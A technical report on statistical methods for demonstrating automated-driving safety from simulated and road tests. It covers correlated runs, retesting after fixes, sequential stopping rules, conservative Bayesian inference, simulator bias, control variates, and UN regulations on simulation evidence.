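Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use the same formula for the correlation between one test and the next. They give several reasons why failures cluster, including that conditions can drift into a region where the software fails and stay there for a while, and that a first error can corrupt the software's memory and cause others. Restarting the driving software between simulations keeps corrupted memory from affecting later runs, but it doesn't prevent the clustering caused by drifting conditions.

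Testers can also get a confidence interval without calculating r, by resampling whole recordings:

1. Draw 1,000 recordings at random from the 1,000, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all ten variants of each and calculate the failure rate.
3. Do this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

In the pilot, resampling whole recordings gives an interval of about 0.7% to 1.3%. Resampling individual runs would break up the clusters and give 0.8% to 1.2%, which is too narrow. With 1,000 variants of each recording, the same mistake would make the interval about ten times too narrow. Recordings can also be related to each other. If 50 of them come from the same wet evening, the tester should resample whole evenings.

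Resampling doesn't work for a campaign with no failures, because every resample has a failure rate of zero. The tester can't estimate r from such a campaign either, but can use an estimate from an earlier version or from near misses, or assume that all variants of a recording pass or fail together. On that assumption, the million runs count as only 1,000 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000.

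### Fixing failures and running the same tests again

Rerunning a failed test is a sensible way to check a repair. But if developers repeat this until every test passes, the result is not a valid estimate of the failure rate.

Suppose an ADS has 1,000 unrelated faults, each causing one failure per million scenarios. It fails in 1,000 scenarios per million, and a random sample of 10,000 scenarios exposes about ten of the faults. The developers repair all ten perfectly, run the same 10,000 scenarios again and get no failures. The zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 300 failures per million, but the true rate is 990. A new sample of 10,000 would probably produce about ten more failures.

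If one large fault had caused all the failures, repairing it would have removed the whole risk, and the rerun would have given the same clean result. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from that result, because the developers kept changing the software until they got it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that later repairs usually achieve less because the most frequent faults show up first. In their data from a command-and-control system, total testing time rose twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. They also warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do, and that in some large systems, repairs eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

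Software that learns from data can also overfit, meaning that it improves on the test cases but not elsewhere. If developers add the failed cut-ins to the training data, the next version may learn little more than how to handle those particular cut-ins.

Testers usually hold out some scenarios that the developers never see, so that the software can't be tuned to them. They have to hold out whole recordings rather than individual runs, because if the software has been trained on 900 variants of a recording, the other 100 are a weak test. Once the developers have studied the failures in a held-out set, they can keep using it to find faults, but the next safety claim needs new scenarios.

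### Comparing many releases

A held-out set also loses its value if a team uses it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 candidate versions each fail in one scenario in 1,000. Each has a 5% chance of passing all of 3,000 independent scenarios. If the versions' results are independent, the chance that at least one passes them all is 64%, and the team may release that version believing it is safer.

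One remedy is to split the permitted 5% chance of passing by luck equally among the versions. With 20 versions, each is allowed 0.25%, which doubles the requirement from 3,000 to 6,000 runs without a failure. This works even if the versions tend to fail in the same scenarios. Choosing a version on one set of scenarios and testing only that version on another often takes less simulation.

Comparing a release with its predecessor in many kinds of scenario has the same problem. With 100 kinds of scenario and a 5% significance level, about five will show a statistically significant difference even if the two releases perform identically.

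Reusing scenarios helps when the only question is which of two versions is better. If version A fails in 100 of 100,000 scenarios and version B fails in 80 of a different 100,000, the difference is 1.5 standard errors and could easily be chance. If instead both versions drive the same scenarios and 70 of the failures are common to both, A fails in 30 scenarios that B passes, and B fails in 10 that A passes. The difference is then 3.2 standard errors. This assumes that the scenarios come from separate recordings and that nobody tuned B on them.

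### Stopping early

A tester who checks the results as they arrive and stops when they look favourable gives the vehicle extra chances to pass. In the earlier mileage example, a vehicle no better than the benchmark has a 5% chance of passing, which rises to 13% if the tester can extend the test after each of the first five deaths.

A rule chosen in advance can allow early stopping without this problem. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares how well two failure rates explain the results so far. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a bad rate of 1 in 1,000 from a good rate of 1 in 10,000, with about a 5% chance of error either way:

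- Accept the vehicle after 3,270 independent runs with no failures. Each failure adds about 2,560 to the number required.
- Reject it if the second failure comes within about 1,850 runs or the third within about 4,400, and so on.

A fixed test of 3,000 runs with no failures allowed would be slightly shorter, but it would reject the good vehicle 26% of the time.

When simulations run in parallel, the first results to arrive are not a random sample, because runs in heavy traffic take longer to compute and runs that end in a crash may finish early. The tester should analyse scenarios in an order fixed beforehand and wait for slow ones.

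Scenario-based testing has no agreed stopping rule. Zhao and colleagues think the rule should depend on how much residual risk assessors are willing to accept.

### What survives a software update

Burton took the strict view that any change to the software restarts the count of road kilometres. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says it is probably infeasible to use data from earlier versions of machine-learning software to support a reliability claim, because nobody can explain the models well enough.

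A record of steady improvement does not guarantee that the latest software version is an improvement. Zhao and colleagues, in their paper on road testing, applied eight models of improving reliability to 528 disengagements that Waymo had reported over 51 months. Their best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. But if the latest update had made the software much worse, the models would not reflect that until the next failure.

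Others hold that a structured argument can justify carrying some evidence over to a new version. Littlewood and Strigini accept this for small changes to systems whose parts interact in simple, well-understood ways, for example when an independent monitor can stop the vehicle. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that such a monitor might keep the overall failure rate roughly constant while the learned software changes. They call this a first approximation, because the monitor has to catch different mistakes when the driving software changes. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes a safety argument that developers revise throughout the vehicle's life and that must also show the product will stay safe over future releases.

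Some kinds of evidence survive an update better than others:

| Evidence from the old version | Value after an update |
|---|---|
| How often each scenario occurs | Still good, unless the new version drives so differently that it meets other situations |
| Tests of the scoring program | Still good for the same kinds of crash |
| Scenarios in which the old version failed | Useful for checking that old faults have not returned, but not a random sample |
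| Runs without a failure | Weak, unless there is a reason to think the new version is no worse |

An old log might record that a safety monitor made an error but not whether the monitor missed a hazard or braked unnecessarily. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that an assessor using such data can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious.

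Simulation makes it much more affordable to follow the strict view. A computing cluster can repeat a whole campaign with new software, which a fleet cannot do with its past road miles. At the prices given earlier, renting machines to simulate 275 million miles in real time costs about $11 million. The new version still needs testing on new scenarios if its developers have used the old ones in their work.

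### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference can combine earlier evidence with new tests. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. However, few assessors can justify a complete prior, and when the tests produce no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's shape.

Conservative Bayesian inference, as Zhao and colleagues apply it to vehicles, requires only two beliefs about the failure rate θ, measured here in deaths per mile:

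1. The probability that θ is no higher than an engineering goal g is c₀.
2. θ is not below some tiny floor, because even perfect software can't prevent every burst tyre. They use 10⁻¹⁵.

Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim that θ is at most b. After n miles without a death, that worst-case prior has only two points. It places all of c₀ exactly at g, the highest rate that counts as meeting the goal. The remaining 1 − c₀ goes just above b, where the vehicle breaks the claim by so little that testing has the least chance of exposing it. The confidence in the claim is then at least

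c₀(1 − g)ⁿ / [c₀(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − c₀)(1 − b)ⁿ]

In their example, b is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and g is a hundredth of that. They calculated the required mileage for prior beliefs of 10% and 90%, and the same formula gives the other two rows:

| Prior probability of meeting the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
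| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

In the 90% row, the assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the vehicle meets the goal and needs 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 2.1. Driving 69 million miles without a death does this, because a vehicle that meets the goal has a 99% chance of doing so, a vehicle with the human death rate has a 47% chance, and 99/47 is 2.1.

The same calculation applies to scenarios. If an assessor is 90% confident before testing that the system meets a goal of at most 1 failure in 10,000 scenarios, it takes 830 runs without a failure, instead of 3,000, to show that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. But no number of failure-free runs can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the worst-case prior assigns no probability to failure rates below it.

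With the 90% prior, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, whereas RAND's method goes from 275 million to 435 million. The worst-case prior now places the belief in a safe vehicle at the floor, where a death would be almost impossible, so the death counts heavily against that belief. The choice of floor seemed harmless before the death but is now one of the most important assumptions in the calculation. Raising it from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² would cut the requirement to about 920 million miles.

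### The "no worse than before" argument

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to new versions. The old version A has a prior belief of 90% that it meets the goal, and 69 million miles without a death. The assessor is 99% confident that the new version B is no worse than A. The worst-case prior now has three cases:

| Case | Prior probability |
|---|---|
| Both versions just meet the goal | 89% |
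| Both are slightly worse than human drivers | 10% |
| A is almost perfect, but B is slightly worse than human drivers | 1% |

A's clean record is evidence against the second case but not the third, because A would have a clean record in the third case too. B therefore needs about 19 million miles of its own to show with 95% confidence that it matches the human rate. If the assessor were certain that B is no worse than A, B would need no miles of its own.

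With 80% confidence instead of 99%, B needs around 170 million miles, more than twice what A needed from scratch. B needs more because the calculation for A started from a strong prior belief about A itself, whereas the one for B relies only on B's resemblance to A. More driving by A barely helps, since under the published formula B's requirement can't fall below about 160 million miles, however long A's record is. After A has driven billions of clean miles, B's requirement even rises, because a record that good is unlikely for a vehicle that only just meets the goal, and the third case becomes the better explanation.

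Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study an easier change, from winter to summer driving with the same vehicle. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse, because difficult scenarios fall from 14% of driving to 9%. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. They leave software updates to future work.

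### Littlewood and Strigini's limit

In 1993 the aviation industry was asking for fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini showed how little testing can contribute to such a claim. For an assessor with no useful prior belief, the chance that a system will run for another t hours, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is 50%, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of 10⁹ hours without a failure, the assessor would first have to observe 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

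A strong prior shortens the test only if the assessor already believes most of what the test would otherwise have to show. Suppose the assessor needs a median of a million hours to the next failure but will test for only 1,000 hours. With a simple form of prior, the assessor must already believe the median is 999,000 hours before the test begins.

Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. Ten thousand simulators running in real time would complete 10⁹ hours in about 11 years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that such tests are now feasible, but point out that confidence then depends on whether the test equipment and the scoring are trustworthy. They also reject the fixed limits that others have attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence obtainable about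 it.

If an assessor suspects that the tests may not reveal failures, a long run of clean tests can reduce confidence in the software. In a simplified version of an example from Salako and Zhao, the assessor gives a 75% chance that the software fails once in 100,000 tests, a 24% chance that it fails slightly more than once in 10,000, and a 1% chance that the tests can't reveal its failures at all. After 100,000 clean tests, confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 rises from 75% to 96%. After a million, it falls to 0.3%, because even software that fails once in 100,000 tests should have failed about ten times by then, so it is more likely that the tests can't reveal failures.

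Confidence falls so far because this prior rules out software much better than the goal. Salako and Zhao found that clean tests never reduce confidence in software that might be perfect. For vehicles, a few isolated failures can eventually lead to more confidence than no failures would, since they suggest that the tests can reveal failures.

### When the prior carries the claim

The obvious objection to conservative Bayesian inference is that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. In the 69-million-mile example, the assessor was already 90% sure before the driving that the vehicle was a hundred times safer than human drivers. After the driving, the assessor was 95% sure that it was at least as safe as them. An assessor who started at 95% would have needed no testing to reach that level of confidence.

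Supporters of the method can reply that it at least makes the belief explicit, so others can challenge it. Zhao and colleagues hope to justify strong priors with simple safety monitors that engineers can verify by conventional means, but they say the problem is unsolved for the levels of safety people want from vehicles.

A developer's past successes are unlikely to be enough evidence that its next vehicle is safe. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula that gives a team with n successes in n similar projects an expected chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again. To reach 90%, the developer would need eight earlier vehicles, all shown to be a hundred times safer than human drivers.

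*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes expanding a fleet in stages, using safe operation at each stage as evidence to support the next. This limits the number of people at risk while the evidence accumulates, but the first stage needs some other justification.

Simulation could supply the prior, a possibility Zhao and colleagues mention. To have 90% confidence that the death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate, a developer would need roughly 21 billion independent simulated miles without a death, in a simulator with no bias. The developer could not then count those miles again as test results.

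## How far a simulated crash rate holds on the road

Every simulator has some bias, so a crash rate measured in simulation may not hold on the road. Nobody can directly observe the true failure rate in either place, so measuring the bias requires separating it from two kinds of chance error.

### Three errors in one difference

Zhao and colleagues split the gap between a simulated estimate and a road estimate into three parts. Write S and R for the true failure rates in the simulator and on the road, and s and r for the estimates from a limited number of tests. Then

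s − r = (s − S) + (S − R) + (R − r)

The first bracket is simulation sampling error, which shrinks as the tester runs more simulations. The second is simulator bias, which stays the same until somebody changes the simulator. The third is road sampling error, which shrinks only with more road tests.

Suppose an ADS crashes in 3 per million scenarios on the road but only 2 per million in the simulator. After 10 million simulated runs, the tester would expect 20 crashes and a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 2.9 per million, which already excludes the road rate. After a billion runs, the interval would be 1.9 to 2.1, narrower but still centered on a rate that is a third too low.

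Biases can also cancel out. Suppose late detection and misjudged gaps each cause 2 crashes per million on the road. A simulator with perfect detection and overly aggressive traffic might produce none of the first kind and 4 of the second, so its total of 4 is correct. If a software update then doubles the late detections, the road rate rises to 6 per million but the simulated rate stays at 4.

### Where the bias comes from

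| Source of bias | How it can mislead | How testers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Simulated pedestrians are easier to detect than real ones | Run the same perception software on matching real and simulated images |
| Vehicle physics | The simulated car stops sooner on a wet road | Send the same commands to the real and simulated cars and compare their paths |
| Other road users | Simulated drivers brake for the ADS more often than real ones do | Compare speeds, gaps and reactions with recorded traffic |
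| Missing situations | The simulator never produces an overturned lorry | Take new incidents from the road and see whether the simulator could have produced them |

The first three checks measure one component at a time, and researchers seldom examine how a discrepancy affects the test result. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measured the gap between simulation and reality or tried to reduce it. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception, but only 34 reported a safety outcome such as crashes or time to collision. Three covered sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together.

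A difference between the simulation and the road affects a test result only if it changes the vehicle's driving enough to turn a pass into a fail, or a fail into a pass. More realistic images may not change the driving or the result, but a small timing error can change both when the vehicle is close to its braking limit, such as when another car cuts in just ahead.

Situations the simulator cannot produce are the hardest to check for. If a tester picks 300 road incidents at random and the simulator could have produced every one, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of incidents, but that 1% could still include most of the fatal crashes.

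Some testers use a second simulator. *SimFusion* (2026) switched between a fast simulator and a more detailed one, and found on average 2.1 times as many failures as testing in the detailed one alone. But agreement between two simulators is weak evidence of what will happen on the road, because both can leave out the same thing.

### The same tests in simulation and reality

The most direct check is to run the same test in simulation and in the physical world. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports doing this with a model car on indoor tracks. The researchers tested two driving programs. One was end-to-end, meaning that a neural network turned camera images directly into commands. The other was modular, meaning that it detected obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path.

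Between full simulation and full reality, they tried two mixtures. In one, the real car moved around the track but its software saw only simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the software saw real sensor data with virtual objects added. A failure was a collision or leaving the lane:

| Program and course | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
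| Both programs, easy course | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| End-to-end, harder course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The car failed 5 of 29 tests in simulation and 7 of 29 in reality. These similar totals could make the simulator look more accurate than it was, because simulation and reality disagreed in every row with a failure in either column. On the harder course, the simulator produced failures that did not occur in reality for one program and missed real failures for the other.

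To find the cause of the modular program's failures, the researchers gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The program then passed all eight tests in simulation and in reality, so the problem was perception. The simulated car's physics were also wrong. Its radius for left turns was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres, while the error for right turns was only 0.16 metres. The researchers suspect that whoever calibrated the simulated car used right turns.

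With so few runs, some of these differences could be due to chance, including the 0 of 8 against 4 of 8. We also can't estimate how large the bias would be for a robotaxi from a model car on a track a few metres across. The experiment is more useful for showing why testers should report the whole table. A pass in simulation followed by a failure in reality creates false confidence, while the opposite result wastes engineers' time. Zhao and colleagues consider the first kind of error potentially catastrophic and the second often tolerable, but a single average difference does not separate the two.

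### Making simulated crashes more realistic

Researchers compare simulated crashes with records of real ones because nobody can stage thousands of real crashes. Many programs that generate crashes make the other car drive straight into the automated vehicle. Real drivers often brake or swerve first, so an automated vehicle that would have avoided the real crash may fail to avoid the simulated version.

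Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, developed a generator called CrashSim that tries to reproduce the seconds before impact:

1. It starts from one of 1,000 recorded 20-second city scenes in the public dataset nuScenes.
2. An AI model that interprets images and text looks at an overhead view and picks a car that could plausibly come into conflict with the ADS vehicle. Its instructions include US statistics on how common each type of crash is.
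3. The program searches reconstructed crashes and near-crashes from SHRP 2, the American study of everyday driving, for one that resembles the situation.
4. A generative model trained on ordinary driving produces new traffic in which the chosen car copies the motion and timing of the real crash.

The researchers divide the lead-up to a crash into forming an intention, noticing the risk and making an emergency response. The emergency response made up 32% of the sequence in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's crashes, and 12% in CrashSim's crashes without the search for a similar real crash. The search therefore closed half of the gap with real crashes on this measure. In two competing generators, the other car mostly kept accelerating into the conflict.

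The mix of crash types was also fairly realistic. With crashes sorted into five broad categories, about 9% of CrashSim's would have to change category to match the real distribution, compared with 28% when the researchers removed the AI model that reads the scene. CrashSim still produced too many lane-change crashes, because nuScenes has so many cars in adjacent lanes.

Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build a set of over 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, on which they tested five planning programs. On a normalised scale, the gap between the best and worst planners was 0.08 in the ordinary scenes and 0.58 in the new set. That makes the set useful for comparing planners, but it has several weaknesses as evidence about the road:

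- The ADS vehicle followed its recorded path while CrashSim generated the traffic, and the scenarios then stayed fixed, so the other car does not react if a planner brakes earlier. The researchers name more reactive traffic as future work.
- The real crashes used for comparison seem to come from the same sources that guided the generator. As with the Michigan traffic model, predicting crashes left out of the process would be a stronger test.
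- All the real crashes involve human drivers, and an ADS may crash in other ways.

CrashSim could make the estimated chance of a crash in a dangerous encounter more accurate, but not the estimated frequency of such encounters.

### Checking whether two rates agree

Zhao and colleagues propose testing the final failure rate itself. A simulator passes if its estimate is within a chosen tolerance of the road estimate, at a chosen confidence level. In their hypothetical example, failures are near misses, the tolerance is 2 percentage points and the confidence level is 95%.

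The ADS drives 500 scenarios drawn at random from the operational distribution on the road and has 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4%. In 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios it has 45, a rate of 2.25%. The check then goes as follows:

1. The difference between the two rates is −1.15 points.
2. The standard error is 0.81 points for the road estimate and 0.33 for the simulated one.
3. Squaring these, adding them and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.88 points for the difference.
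4. A normal curve centred on −1.15 with that standard error has 83% of its area between −2 and 2. This is below 95%, so the simulator fails.

The tester first tries more runs, then improves the simulator:

| Check | Simulated near misses | Rate | Difference from the road | Calculated chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 of 2,000 | 2.25% | −1.15 points | 83% |
| After more runs | 102 of 4,000 | 2.55% | −0.85 points | 91% |
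| After improving the simulator | 58 of 2,000 | 2.9% | −0.5 points | 95% |

The second result is better mainly because the simulated rate happened to rise. If it had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the chance of agreement only to 84%, and unlimited runs only to 85%, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from the road sample.

The improved simulator narrowly passes, so the tester runs it 50,000 times and gets 1,415 near misses, a rate of 2.83% with a 95% interval of 2.7% to 3.0%. The 500 road scenarios give an interval of 1.8% to 5.0%, about 11 times as wide.

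Reporting the narrow simulated interval as the road rate would be a mistake, because the simulator passed a check that allows a bias of 2 points either way. With that much bias, the road rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 5.0%, a wider range than the road tests gave on their own. Correcting for the estimated bias doesn't help either. The simulated rate of 2.83% is 0.57 points below the road estimate, so adding 0.57 gives 3.4%, the original road estimate with its original uncertainty.

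The tester would need about 60,000 road scenarios to know the simulator's bias as precisely as the simulated rate. With that many, the tester would hardly need the simulator to measure near misses.

Repeating the check against the same 500 road scenarios can also lead engineers to fit the simulator to chance variation in that sample. If the true road rate were 2.25%, the first simulator would have been exactly right, but the road sample would still have about a 6% chance of containing 17 or more near misses. Adjusting the simulator to match would then make it less accurate. Using a new road sample after each change would reduce this risk. Even when the rates agree, the simulated and real failures can be entirely different, as they were for the model car.

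### When the road sample contains no failures

Zhao and colleagues warn that the check can be misleading for rare failures, because a small road sample usually contains none. At two scenarios per mile, an ADS that matched the human rate of 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles would have less than a 0.2% chance of crashing in 500 scenarios.

If there are no crashes in the road tests, the estimated road crash rate and its estimated standard error are both zero. If the simulated runs also contain no crashes, the calculated chance of agreement is 100%, even if the simulator lets cars pass through each other. 500 road scenarios without a crash show only that the crash rate is below 0.6% with 95% confidence, and that limit is more than 3,000 times the human rate in this example. A tolerance of 2 percentage points is also far too wide when the true rate is around one in a million. Zhao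 and colleagues note that relative error often matters more for safety cases.

Zhao and colleagues treat a failed check as a good sign that the simulator is inaccurate or the road sample unusual, but they don't treat a pass as proof that the simulator is accurate. To trust a simulator for rare failures, an assessor also needs evidence about its physical models and the quality of its development, which formal qualification tries to provide. Zhao and colleagues want to combine this evidence with test results in a Bayesian argument, but leave that to future work.

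### Using simulation to sharpen a road estimate

The agreement test compares totals from different scenarios. A tester can get more out of the same road tests by simulating each of those scenarios too. If the road sample happened to be unusually hard, the simulator will probably show it, and the tester can adjust for it. This is the method of control variates:

estimate = road rate + β × (simulated rate in all the extra runs − simulated rate in the paired runs)

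The factor β depends on how closely the paired results move together. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate. For example, if it makes every gap half a metre too short, the error appears in both simulated averages and cancels.

With n paired tests, k extra simulated runs and a correlation of ρ between paired outcomes, the best β multiplies the variance of the road estimate by

1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)

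With ample simulation, k/(k + n) is close to 1. A correlation of 0.8 then reduces the variance to 1 − 0.8² = 36% of its original value, so the tester needs only about 36% as many road tests for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.5, the tester needs 75% as many, and with 0.95, about 10%.

Suppose the tester in the near-miss example also simulates the 500 road scenarios and again gets 17 near misses, 14 of them in the same scenarios as the real ones. The correlation between simulated and real outcomes is 0.82. The simulated rate is 3.4% in these scenarios but 2.83% in the 50,000 extra runs, which suggests that the road sample was harder than average. The adjustment lowers the estimate to 2.9% and narrows the interval from 1.8%–5.0% to about 2.0%–3.9%. Road tests alone would need around 1,500 scenarios to produce an interval that narrow.

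Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied the method to real driving. This is the source of NVIDIA's claim that simulation can cut the variance of road measurements by up to 83%. They reconstructed recorded drives in an internal simulator and let the same driving software drive through them:

| Measurement | Paired tests | Extra simulated runs | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
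| Nearest distance to another vehicle, intersections | 138 | 781 | 82.9% |
| Distance from lane centre, intersections | 138 | 781 | 81.7% |
| Nearest distance to another vehicle, curves | 75 | 423 | 69.5% |
| Distance from lane centre, curves | 75 | 423 | 74.3% |

In the first row, 138 paired tests were as informative as 807 road tests. The correlation was above 0.9 for both measurements, so the main remaining limit was the small number of simulated runs. With so few runs, even a perfect correlation could not have reduced the variance by more than 85%.

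The method reduces variance much less when the simulator predicts poorly. For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real speed errors was 0.07, and the variance fell by only 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used some of the pairs to learn a better prediction from the simulated results, which increased the reduction to 6%. They say achieving this without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but they don't count the pairs used for learning. Based on the variances, it would have taken about 6% more.

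*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies a closely related method to robot arms. Its confidence intervals are more conservative because they are valid even for small samples. Simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25%, but in one example the gap between simulation and reality was so large that simulation gave no benefit.

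### Why crashes are harder than distances

Every drive gives a measurement of the nearest distance to another car, but very few drives include a crash. At the human rate, it would take about 5 million miles to collect 17 police-reported crashes, the same number of events as in the near-miss example, and a billion miles to collect 17 fatal ones. If none of the paired tests contains a crash, the correlation can't be measured. The formula then gives a crash rate of zero with zero variance, the same failure as in the agreement test.

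High correlations between simulated and real crashes are also hard to achieve. When crashes are equally common in simulation and on the road, the correlation is roughly the share of real crashes that also happen in simulation. A correlation of 0.8 therefore requires reproducing about four out of five real crashes, which is hard because a slight difference in timing can turn a crash into a near miss. If the simulator produces four times as many crashes as occur on the road, the correlation can't exceed 0.5, even if every real crash is reproduced.

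A separate experiment in Sim2Val gives some evidence of this difficulty. Luo and colleagues used open-loop simulation, which takes less computation, to predict the results of closed-loop simulation. The two had a correlation of 0.43 on whether the time to collision fell below one second at intersections, so open-loop results can reduce the number of closed-loop tests needed by at most 18%.

Measuring the human death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles of driving. With a correlation of 0.8, control variates would reduce that to about 3.2 billion, which is still impractical. Luo and colleagues say that their method estimates averages and may not fully capture safety-critical concerns. The method also assumes that the tests are a random sample of driving, but companies often collect the situations that interest them.

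### What a tester can claim

The claim a tester can make depends on what they know about the bias:

| Bias | What the tester can claim | In the near-miss example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | The road rate is no higher than the simulated upper limit plus the largest possible bias | At most 5.0%, if the bias is within 2 points |
| Estimated from road tests | A road rate, with an interval that includes the road sampling error | 1.8% to 5.0%, or 2.0% to 3.9% with paired tests |
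| Unknown | A rate in the simulator only | 2.7% to 3.0% of simulated scenarios |

The bound on the bias applies only to the software and conditions for which it was established, and it limits how strong the safety claim can be. If the bias could be as large as one crash per million miles, no number of crash-free simulated miles can show that the road rate is below that. The human rate for fatal crashes is 1.69 per 100 million miles, so showing that an ADS does better would require a bound smaller than that. None of the experiments above comes close to establishing one.

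A tester who estimates the simulator's bias can make a claim about crash rates on the road, but the precision of that estimate depends on the number of road tests. The tester has to report that number alongside the number of simulated runs. Otherwise, readers could mistake 50,000 simulations checked against 500 road scenarios for 50,000 road scenarios.

When the bias is unknown, simulation can still find faults for engineers to confirm on a test track. It can also help compare two software versions, provided the change between them doesn't involve something the simulator gets wrong. If the new version uses a different camera, for example, the simulator may render one camera's images more realistically than the other's, so the version that scores better may not be safer.

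## What approval rules and standards ask of simulation evidence

When a manufacturer submits simulation results to get an ADS approved, the authority must decide how far to trust the simulator. The newest rules require the manufacturer to document the simulator's limits and defend its use, but they don't set a maximum bias or a minimum number of runs.

### Two UN rules, one of them still a draft

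In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for two sets of rules on automated driving. Their technical requirements match, but they belong to different treaties because countries approve vehicles in different ways:

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| How it works | An authority approves a vehicle type before sale, and other countries recognise the approval | Each country decides how much to put into its own law |
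| Status in early December 2026 | Draft, open to objections until the end of January 2027 | In the UN's registry since 24 June, with no force in a country until that country adopts it |

After the vote, UN News reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives a later date for Regulation 185. The regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, and it takes effect on the day of adoption. The title of *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, an article by an engineer at the simulation company rFpro, London, was therefore premature.

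Twelve parties voted for GTR 26, including the EU, China and the United States, and three abstained, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party should then start putting some or all of the text into national law, or tell the UN why it can't.

Both texts will probably change. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, reports that seven parties have proposed at least two rounds of amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029.

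### What goes into a safety case

Both rules centre on the safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each step. An invented safety case for motorway cut-ins might include:

- **Claim:** the ADS poses no unreasonable risk in cut-ins.
- **Argument:** the tests covered the gaps and speeds that occur on these motorways, and the simulated car brakes like the real one.
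- **Evidence:** 100,000 simulated cut-ins, 60 braking tests on a track, and recordings of cut-ins from road trials.

The evidence has to combine virtual, track and road tests. In this example the track tests mainly support the simulation, and the road trials show whether the simulated gaps and speeds are realistic.

The authority reviews the safety case and audits the company's safety management system, its procedures for managing risk throughout the vehicle's life. It can also run confirmatory tests. The European Commission has proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that would let authorities run these tests in simulation, within the simulator's capabilities. Under other draft guidance, an assessor could ask for variations on the manufacturer's scenarios. These variations can expose software that the developers tuned to the original tests. But if the authority uses the manufacturer's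 simulator, any bias in it will also affect the authority's results.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after deployment. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, complained in February that the draft of GTR 26 gave no guidance on how many scenarios are "sufficient" and did not define when validation is complete. A manufacturer could therefore submit 10,000 runs or 10 million, as long as the authority accepts its reasons for stopping there.

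### Showing that a simulator is credible

According to London, the draft GTR asked manufacturers to document where a simulation toolchain (the simulator and the programs connected to it) applies, what it assumes and what makes its results uncertain. They would also have to estimate its numerical errors and explain any differences between simulated and real results. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the February draft also covered the qualifications of individual staff. A change in June added a paragraph on documenting each toolchain's scope and limitations.

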